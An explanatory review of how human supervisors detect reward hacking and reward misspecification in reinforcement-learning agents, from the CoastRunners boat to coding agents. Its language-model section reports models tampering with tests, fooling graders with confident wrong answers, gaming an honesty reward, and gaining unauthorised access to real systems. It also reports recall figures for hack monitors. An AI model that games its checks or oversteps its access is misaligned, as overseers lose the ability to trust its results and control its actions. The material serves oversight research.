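# Human review of reinforcement-learning agents: how supervisors detect misbehaviour caused by the reward

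## Agents, rewards and the people who review them

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Engineers have used the method to produce programs that play board games and video games, control robots, recommend films and, more recently, write and run software. The scoring rule stands in for what the designers want, often imperfectly, so a program can score very well while doing something nobody intended.

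To catch misbehaviour caused by the reward, human reviewers read the scoring rule, watch the program act and study explanations of its choices. They use what they find to decide whether to retrain the program, restrict it or put it to use. This is harder than it sounds, partly because the score is the easiest number to look at and also the number that training has pushed up.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI researchers trained that year to play CoastRunners, a video game about racing motorboats. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark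 of how well learning systems play racing games.

The trained program steered into an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. It turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

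The program is an *agent*, a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and so affects what happens next. Its *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numbers that training adjusts. A reviewer therefore cannot read the policy like a list of instructions. Some policies also choose partly at random, so an agent that behaves well in one run may behave differently in the next.

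The *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, writes it as r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), so the reward at step t depends on the current situation s_t, the action a_t and the situation that follows. In the boat race, R gives points for hitting targets. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run, here one attempt at the race from start to end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a trajectory. Many systems discount later rewards, so the total becomes r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now.

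A *Q-value* is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The following figures for the boat are invented and ignore discounting. The boat is at the mouth of the lagoon, and each target is worth 100 points. Continuing along the course would hit 20 more targets, so that action has a Q-value of 2,000. Turning into the lagoon leaves time for eight circles with three targets in each, so its Q-value is 2,400. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value turns into the lagoon, and it has not miscalculated or mispredicted anything. If the designers had awarded 500 points for crossing the finishing line, continuing along the course would have had a Q-value of 2,500, and the same agent would have done that instead.

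The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not the reward function captures it. A mismatch between the two is *reward misspecification*, and behaviour that earns high reward while failing the true objective is *reward hacking*. Misspecification comes in several kinds, and other problems can produce similar behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for targets in the boat race as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn. In this case the shaping reward changed which policy earned the most reward. They also point out that whether such behaviour is a problem depends on the purpose. Finding a loophole is a success for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring strategies, but a problem for someone who wants a boat to finish a race.

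### Watching the score and watching the video

A supervisor who saw only the score would have seen that the agent beat human players by a fifth, and could reasonably have concluded that it was a good racer. Scores from a thousand more runs would have made the average more precise, but would not have shown that the boat never finished the race.

A supervisor who watched the video would have noticed the problem within a few circles. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to prevent the circling. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because a reviewer needs no expertise to see that the boat is on fire and circling a lagoon instead of winning the race.

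The video does not show why the boat behaves this way, though. A boat that crashes and catches fire looks much like one steered by an agent with too little training. The agent might also have misread the track, or the game might have had a bug. The best clue in the recording is that the boat times its circles precisely, which an incompetent agent would not manage. A supervisor who watched the score counter alongside the video would have seen the points jump with every target and understood why the boat was circling.

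*Detection* is noticing that something is wrong, and *diagnosis* is finding the cause. The video of the boat was enough for detection, but diagnosis also required knowing what the agent was rewarded for.

### Failures and faults

Software engineers make a related distinction between a *failure*, visible bad behaviour, and a *fault*, its underlying cause. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays a strategy game built in StarCraft II. It defines a failure as a visible decision that is inadequate by the standards of the person judging it, so two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a failure has occurred. A bad decision counts as a failure even if the agent later recovers and wins.

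They compare a fault to a disease and the failure to its symptom. Identifying a fault is necessary for fixing it but may not be sufficient, just as identifying a disease may not be enough to cure it.

A fault can also exist without a symptom. The agent in their game chose its moves by predicting what would happen after each one, and some of its predictions were impossible. In one, two units of the same type would appear in the next round, although the player had a single building that could produce only one per round. In another, the agent gave one purchase a 0.1% chance of winning and a nearly identical purchase more than 99%. An agent with faults like these may still make a sensible move. A reviewer who looks only at moves would approve it based on what Khanna and colleagues call "lucky guesses".

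For their game, they define a fault as erroneous reasoning by the agent. This is too narrow for the boat, whose reasoning was sound given its reward. They build on an older engineering definition that covers both cases: an underlying cause or condition that may lead to a failure. The boat's failure was not finishing the race, and its fault was a reward based on targets instead of progress. The distinction matters when repairing the agent. Fencing off the lagoon would have removed the failure but left the fault in place, and the agent might have used another cluster of targets just as well.

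### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer finds faults. *Recall* is the share of real faults the reviewer finds, and *precision* is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real faults.

Suppose an agent has ten faults. A cautious reviewer files five reports, four of which describe different real faults. Recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. An eager reviewer files 40 reports, eight of which describe different real faults. Recall is 80%, but precision is only 20%, and a developer who acts on the reports will investigate 32 problems that do not exist. Which reviewer is more useful depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and how much time the developer has.

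Precision is fairly easy to measure because someone can check each report. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many faults a real agent has, so researchers test reviewers on known faults. Khanna and colleagues collected ten faults from their agent's own mistakes, exaggerated those whose effects were too small to notice easily, and made sure that all ten appeared in the explanations every participant saw.

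The same measures apply to automated detectors. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic described running its training monitor on a set of known reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. One of the hacks it did not catch reliably involves the model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a second model, acting as grader, accepts it. The 90% figure measures recall only on hacks that somebody thought to include, and recall on hacks that nobody has yet imagined could be much lower.

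### When people can review

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people are part of reinforcement learning even when the finished agent works alone, because they define the problem, write the reward and decide when the agent is ready. Their survey divides the process into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and reviewers can examine something different in each phase. A team can return to an earlier phase when it finds a flaw.

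Before training, reviewers can examine the reward. For CoastRunners, they could have asked whether a boat could score highly without finishing the race. Flaws are easy to correct at this stage, but there is no behaviour to watch yet, so reviewers have to imagine what an agent might do. Anthropic checks its training environments (the simulated tasks and their scoring) for reward hacks before training. It found and fixed numerous problems this way while preparing Mythos Preview, but still trained on some flawed environments that the check had missed. The company had not measured how effective the check is.

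During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals. Reviewers can use them to see how behaviour changes, and developers can return to an earlier one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February of that year. Staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began.

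Once training ends, reviewers can test the finished agent before release. In Retzlaff and colleagues' scheme, domain experts decide at this stage whether the agent is ready, needs more training, or shows that the team defined the problem badly. However, reviewers see the agent only in the situations they thought to test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and acknowledged that it had received no warning of misalignment that severe from its pre-release audits.

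The last opportunity to detect misbehaviour comes when the agent is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave some of its own staff access to a model built for long-running tasks. The trial revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Real use provides the most realistic evidence, but only after the agent has had a chance to do harm, which is a good reason to begin with a small group.

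### Who reviews, and what they can see

Reviewers differ in what they know, and at least as much in what they are shown. The boat race shows how much this can affect the result.

| Reviewer | What this person usually sees | In the boat race |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The reward function, training scores, checkpoints and recordings | Could connect the circling to the points for targets, but only after watching a recording |
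| Domain expert, such as an experienced player | Replays, sometimes with explanations of the agent's choices | Would recognise a bad race at once, but might not know what the reward pays for |
| Crowd rater, paid to judge samples of behaviour | Short clips, often two to compare | Might see only a boat hitting targets skilfully, if the clip ends before the circle does |
| User | The agent's behaviour in their own use of it | Would find that the boat never finishes, after release |

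The 65 people in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues were domain experts of this sort. Each had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, and none had taken a course in AI. They watched a replay, wrote down what they expected the agent to do next, and then saw a diagram of its predictions for five of the 20 actions it had considered, with its estimated chance of winning for each. Someone who knows the rules can spot an impossible predicted position without knowing anything about the neural network that produced it.

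Raters have less information than developers. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object and whose reward came from human judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be grasping the object. This fooled the evaluator, who saw only the camera image. A developer who checked the object's position in the simulator would have known that the hand wasn't holding it.

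Users care about individual cases. Khanna and colleagues imagine a person looking after a grandparent from a distance, who must decide whether to follow a system's advice right away. Knowing that the system performs well on average is not enough to decide this, and the caregiver knows things about the grandparent that no developer does.

Reviewers with access and expertise can still make mistakes. Anthropic found cases in which automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed training environment but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in use longer than it should have.

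### Language-model agents

Most early examples come from games and simulated robots, but companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Such a model becomes an agent when it can run commands, edit files or browse the web. Its reward may depend on whether its code passes a set of tests, or on a grade from another model. Its trajectory is a *transcript*, a record of the text the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results.

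Coding agents have nearly the same problem as the boat. A supervisor who sees only the test results cannot tell whether a model repaired the program or tampered with the tests, because every test can pass either way. A supervisor who read the transcript would see the difference. In September 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

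Reviewers cannot realistically read everything at this scale. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person still had to check whether the automated checks were right about every environment they flagged.

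## How a wrong reward produces misbehaviour, and what else looks the same

In both the boat race and coding tasks, training pushes up a different number from the one the designers care about. The *proxy reward* is the reward function that training uses. The *true reward* is the one that would capture the designers' objective, and usually nobody has written it down.

For any reward function R, let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over a trajectory. Training searches for a policy with a high J_proxy, but the designers want a high J_true. The search does not use J_true, so training favours changes that raise J_proxy regardless of their effect on J_true.

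### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. For a given environment and set of policies, a proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the result. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the score never worsens the result.

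Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. It sometimes gives a better and a worse result the same score, but it never scores the worse one higher.

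Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives a score of 1 for each room cleaned. Cleaning more rooms is then always better by both measures. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), even though the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5).

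These cases are safe only if the robot does not act at random. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight actions in different proportions, some small change in how often the policy takes each action raises one total and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as high as possible.

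Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. It counts pairs of policies that no training run would encounter, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The strict definition implies that almost any imperfect reward could go wrong, but the looser one is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, which is whether training has made the agent worse than one they already had.

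### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often this happens and what makes it worse. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies and then measured the true reward, which they had also written. They used four simulated environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that behave like human drivers.
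- In a model of COVID-19 based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give.

They sorted the flaws into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly when the designers also want low carbon emissions. An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of average commuting time. A *scope* misspecification measures the right thing over too small an area. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

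| Environment | Kind | Flaw in the proxy | Low true reward? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
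| COVID-19 | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxy rewards led to a policy with low true reward. The researchers chose the flaws in these proxies, so this fraction does not estimate how often real rewards fail.

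The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The clearest case involved cars joining a highway from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But average commuting time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

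In the COVID-19 model, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political consequences of imposing strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. In the diabetes simulator, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the cost to a poorer patient, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved, though a patient who could easily afford it might call this a success.

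They also varied three other kinds of capability. When they trained longer on the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward first rose and then fell, even though they list this proxy among the four that did not produce misalignment. Finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulator left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Wider testing for infection, which gave the COVID-19 agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly.

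### Sudden changes and how to detect them

In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. On the highway, the behaviour changed abruptly from merging a little more slowly to stopping on the ramp and never merging. A supervisor who had studied several smaller agents would have seen acceptable behaviour and had little reason to expect this change in the next one.

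Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward gives limited protection. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per agent, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was usually strongly positive, even when the agent hacked the reward. Only the speed-based highway proxy had a negative correlation. The correlation depends on which situations a policy visits, and it was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, so checking only an early agent would overstate how safe the proxy is.

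They then asked whether a program could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. In their task, Polynomaly, the detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have verified to be acceptable but need not be very good. The detector compares the trusted policy's action probabilities with those of an unknown policy and flags large differences. The researchers tested several such detectors on 74 policies from the traffic and COVID-19 simulators. One researcher had labelled 38 of these policies problematic based on their true reward.

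The main measure is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. A detector that averaged the difference over a whole run achieved 88.9% on a highway bottleneck, but only 52.7% on the merging task with the speed proxy and 45.2% on COVID-19. One that used the range of differences within a run achieved 88.1% on COVID-19 and 57.1% on the traffic proxy with too narrow a scope. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a supervisor would not know in advance which to choose. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough. Another basic weakness of the method is that a policy much better than the trusted one will also differ from it.

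### More capable agents since 2022

Later work, mostly on language models, does not show that more capable agents always hack more. Two studies resemble the original experiment in changing the size of the model while keeping the reward the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, with a fairly weak model as grader. That grader gave all three similar final scores. A panel of stronger models gave the larger ones higher scores, the reverse of the highway result, but models of every size still exploited the weak grader.

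*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rewards for models that answer questions about images. With the better reward and clean data, the hacking rate fell from 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9% for one with 32 billion. With the worse reward, the signal pointed in the wrong direction at every size, so using a larger model did not make up for it.

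Finished models are harder to compare, because they differ in training as well as capability. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tasks that they cannot complete honestly, so passing the tests is evidence of cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, which did best on the ordinary versions of the tasks, cheated on 54.0% of one impossible set. However, newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

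*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents assignments that call for honest work and plants clues to a shortcut. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models did on the same tasks, and took a smaller share of the shortcuts they found. But nine newer agents differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts overall. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain a range that wide, so training probably matters a great deal.

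*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. Even the strongest had some gap, and the gap in the worst cases grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The gap includes both deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, and genuine attempts that failed to make the features work together. Those failed attempts may be part of the reason weaker models do worse.

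These results are compatible if capability has two effects. A more capable agent is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at the intended task, so it gains less from using them. When the task is impossible, the agent can earn the reward only through a loophole. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found less hacking among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

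Sudden change has also appeared in language models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when models began to cheat in training, the true reward stopped rising in two of them and fell in two others. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when hacking begins in 325 training runs on coding problems. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half the model's attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Even so, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical onset for a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the larger model were used as the prediction. Sudden hacking is therefore more predictable than it appeared in 2022, at least when developers already know the hack and can detect it.

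### The pit

An agent's bad behaviour and a flaw in its reward do not together prove that the flaw caused the behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, starting in one corner. The goal, worth 10 points, is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two squares are pits, with a default penalty of 10 points that users can change. Reaching a pit or the goal ends the attempt, and the agent loses 0.1 points for every other step. Later rewards count for less, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

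The agent learned to head for a pit in all ten repetitions of each experiment, whether the pit reward was +5 or +20. Anyone watching would see the same behaviour and probably blame the reward both times.

The shortest route to the goal has seven ordinary steps followed by the reward of 10, so its value from the start is

10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 6.38.

The nearest pit is four steps away. If its reward is P, going there is worth

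Pγ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) = 0.857P − 0.285.

For P = 5 the pit is worth about 4.00, less than the goal, so the goal is still the better choice under this reward function. The agent has failed to learn this because it keeps falling into a pit before it finds the goal. Each fall ends the attempt, so the agent rarely updates its estimates for the earlier squares with the goal's higher value. For P = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and the agent is correctly maximising a bad reward. The two routes are equally good at P = 7.774, so heading for the pit is a sign of poor training when P is lower and of a wrong reward when P is higher.

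Supervisors can separate the two cases by comparing the agent's policy with the best possible policy under the same reward. In a small, fully known environment, *value iteration* calculates the best policy exactly. At +5, the best policy goes to the goal but the agent does not, while at +20 both go to the pit. Jueng admits to initially mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic game or a coding task, but a reviewer can often use a simpler version of the test. The reviewer produces a good example of the intended behaviour, by hand if necessary, and scores it with the agent's reward function. If the example scores higher than the agent's own behaviour, the agent has not learned what the reward favours. If the agent's behaviour scores higher, the two runs are an example of the reversed ranking in the definition of hackability. The example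 has to be good, since a clumsy one might score lower only because it is clumsy. If outcomes depend on chance, the reviewer needs to compare averages over many runs.

Stopping the misbehaviour by changing the reward does not prove that the reward caused it. Restoring the pit penalty to −10 would stop the +5 agent from seeking pits, but better exploration could also have fixed that agent. With a pit reward of +20, better exploration would only make the agent reach the pit more reliably. The +5 reward is still hackable in the strict sense, because a wandering route that reaches the goal in 20 steps is worth only about 2.5, so the reward ranks some bad behaviour above some good behaviour.

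### Six causes of the same failure

A wrong reward and poor training are two of at least six causes that a reviewer may need to separate.

| Cause | What is wrong | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The reward function favours the bad behaviour | The agent's run outscores a good example of the intended behaviour |
| Poor training | The agent has not learned what the reward favours | The good example outscores the agent's run, even in familiar situations |
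| Faulty perception | The agent's input omits or distorts something important | The agent acts well when it receives the correct information |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent learned a different goal that matched the reward in training | The agent acts skilfully but scores badly in new situations where the goals differ |
| Mistaken expectation | The supervisor is wrong about what the agent can do or what its actions lead to | The supervisor's predictions are wrong even when told which action the agent takes |
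| Failed action | An action does not have its usual effect | The next situation is not one that the action should produce |

Supervisors can start by scoring the bad run with the reward function. A higher score than the intended behaviour would get suggests a wrong reward or a mistaken expectation, while a lower score suggests one of the other four causes. Misbehaviour can also have more than one cause. For example, some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents survived without shooting by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

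Faulty perception is easy to miss because the reviewer often sees more than the agent does. The COVID-19 agent, for instance, received test results but not the true number of infections. It might relax restrictions during an outbreak because the tests had missed it. A reviewer can check this by comparing the agent's recorded input with the true state of the simulation, then replaying the same moment with the correct figures. The problem can also lie inside the network, which may ignore something on the screen, even the agent's own ship.

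*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) proposes identifying failed actions by comparing the recorded situations with those that the policy and a simulator would produce. A robot that chooses to turn left but goes straight may have a sound policy but a broken wheel. If each action has one possible result, a single mismatch identifies the failed action. When results depend on chance, or the record has gaps, several explanations may fit.

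### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward in training is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

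The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered.

Langosco and colleagues point out that a misgeneralising agent, unlike a reward hacker, scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Misgeneralisation also differs from a general failure to cope with new situations, because the agent keeps its skills. An agent that had lost them would have died or got stuck instead of running smoothly past the coin.

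Reviewers need a baseline for this test, because an agent heading for the end of the level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result could look like partial success, but the small difference could simply reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

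Working out which goal the agent has learned takes further tests. Langosco and colleagues considered two possibilities, moving right and moving to the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports moving right. They also examined the agent's *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but the estimates were much higher near the end wall. The critic therefore assigned high value to reaching the wall while the policy went right, so a reviewer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have got it wrong.

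More varied training largely solved the problem without any change to the reward. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. These results are good evidence that the reward was not at fault, but varying the training levels this way requires someone to guess which two things training has failed to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that choose levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not eliminate it.

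Sometimes the designers have not decided what the right goal is. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this choice was a failure depends on which the designers wanted.

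Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used choices like this to measure what agents pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, with 100 attempts per pair. A simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target did not have. An agent's latest reward may therefore not explain its behaviour, so reviewers may need to know its earlier rewards too.

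### The wrong switch

A supervisor can also write a reward that would work if the world were as they imagined it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused them. The supervisor rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, so the agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

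Their framework uses two models of the task. The human model describes what the supervisor believes actions do, and the robot model describes what they really do. The supervisor expects the agent to visit certain states with a certain frequency, which is zero for a forbidden state and above zero for a goal. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the supervisor thinks it could produce meets these expectations in the human model. It is *misspecified* if some policy that maximises it breaks an expectation in the robot model.

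Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward works in both models. In the switch example, any reward that makes the agent press the right switch looks wrong to the supervisor. They conclude that searching for one "true" reward makes no sense in such cases. However, the example depends on rewarding the action of pressing a switch, which they do because the agent cannot act after reaching an end state. A reward for arriving in the safe state would have worked despite the supervisor's confusion. This is a good reason to reward results instead of actions where possible, but doing so does not help a supervisor who has overlooked a possible result.

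A reviewer can distinguish this cause from an ordinary wrong reward by asking the supervisor what each action will lead to before showing them the run. The designers of the boat race could presumably have said what happens when a boat hits a target, but they had not realised how many points it could collect by circling. The supervisor with the switches would be wrong even about an action's immediate effect. In that case, the repair includes correcting the supervisor's beliefs, because the supervisor would otherwise reject a corrected reward.

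Mechergui and Sreedharan also developed an algorithm that infers the supervisor's likely expectations from the reward. It assumes that the supervisor expected the agent to behave optimally in the human model. In that model, a state might be forbidden if no optimal policy visits it, and might be a goal if every optimal policy does. The algorithm looks for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the robot model. If it finds none, it asks questions such as "do I need to avoid s?", where s is a state.

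The tests covered five kinds of grid world with errors in the human model, such as a movable walkway that the supervisor did not know about. On walkway grids of 11 squares by 11, the algorithm needed about 14 questions on average and just over two minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers a single intended reward and asks no questions, broke 3.6 expectations on average in the same grids. However, the algorithm had access to the human model from the start. The answers also came from the correct solution instead of from people, and a real supervisor who has confused two switches might answer incorrectly.

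## Checking the reward before and during training

Even people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards that fail, including for tasks as small as a four-by-four grid. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 of them at work. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

Their task, Hungry Thirsty, puts food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and the ten whose agents did best would earn a bonus.

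A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise describes the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added something to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to calculate the best policy under each submitted reward, so poor training could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) described a different task from the one the participants intended.

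### Judging one moment at a time

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1 point, and that being both was worst and should lose 1 point. The participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and took away 0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely, even though each number looks reasonable alone. An agent that keeps drinking can collect up to 0.3 × 200 = 60 points without ever eating. Leaving the water is risky because, if the food is nine steps away, the chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and a hungry, thirsty agent loses a point for every step back to the water.

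About 83% of the participants chose reward values by rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. The points for targets in the boat race have the same flaw.

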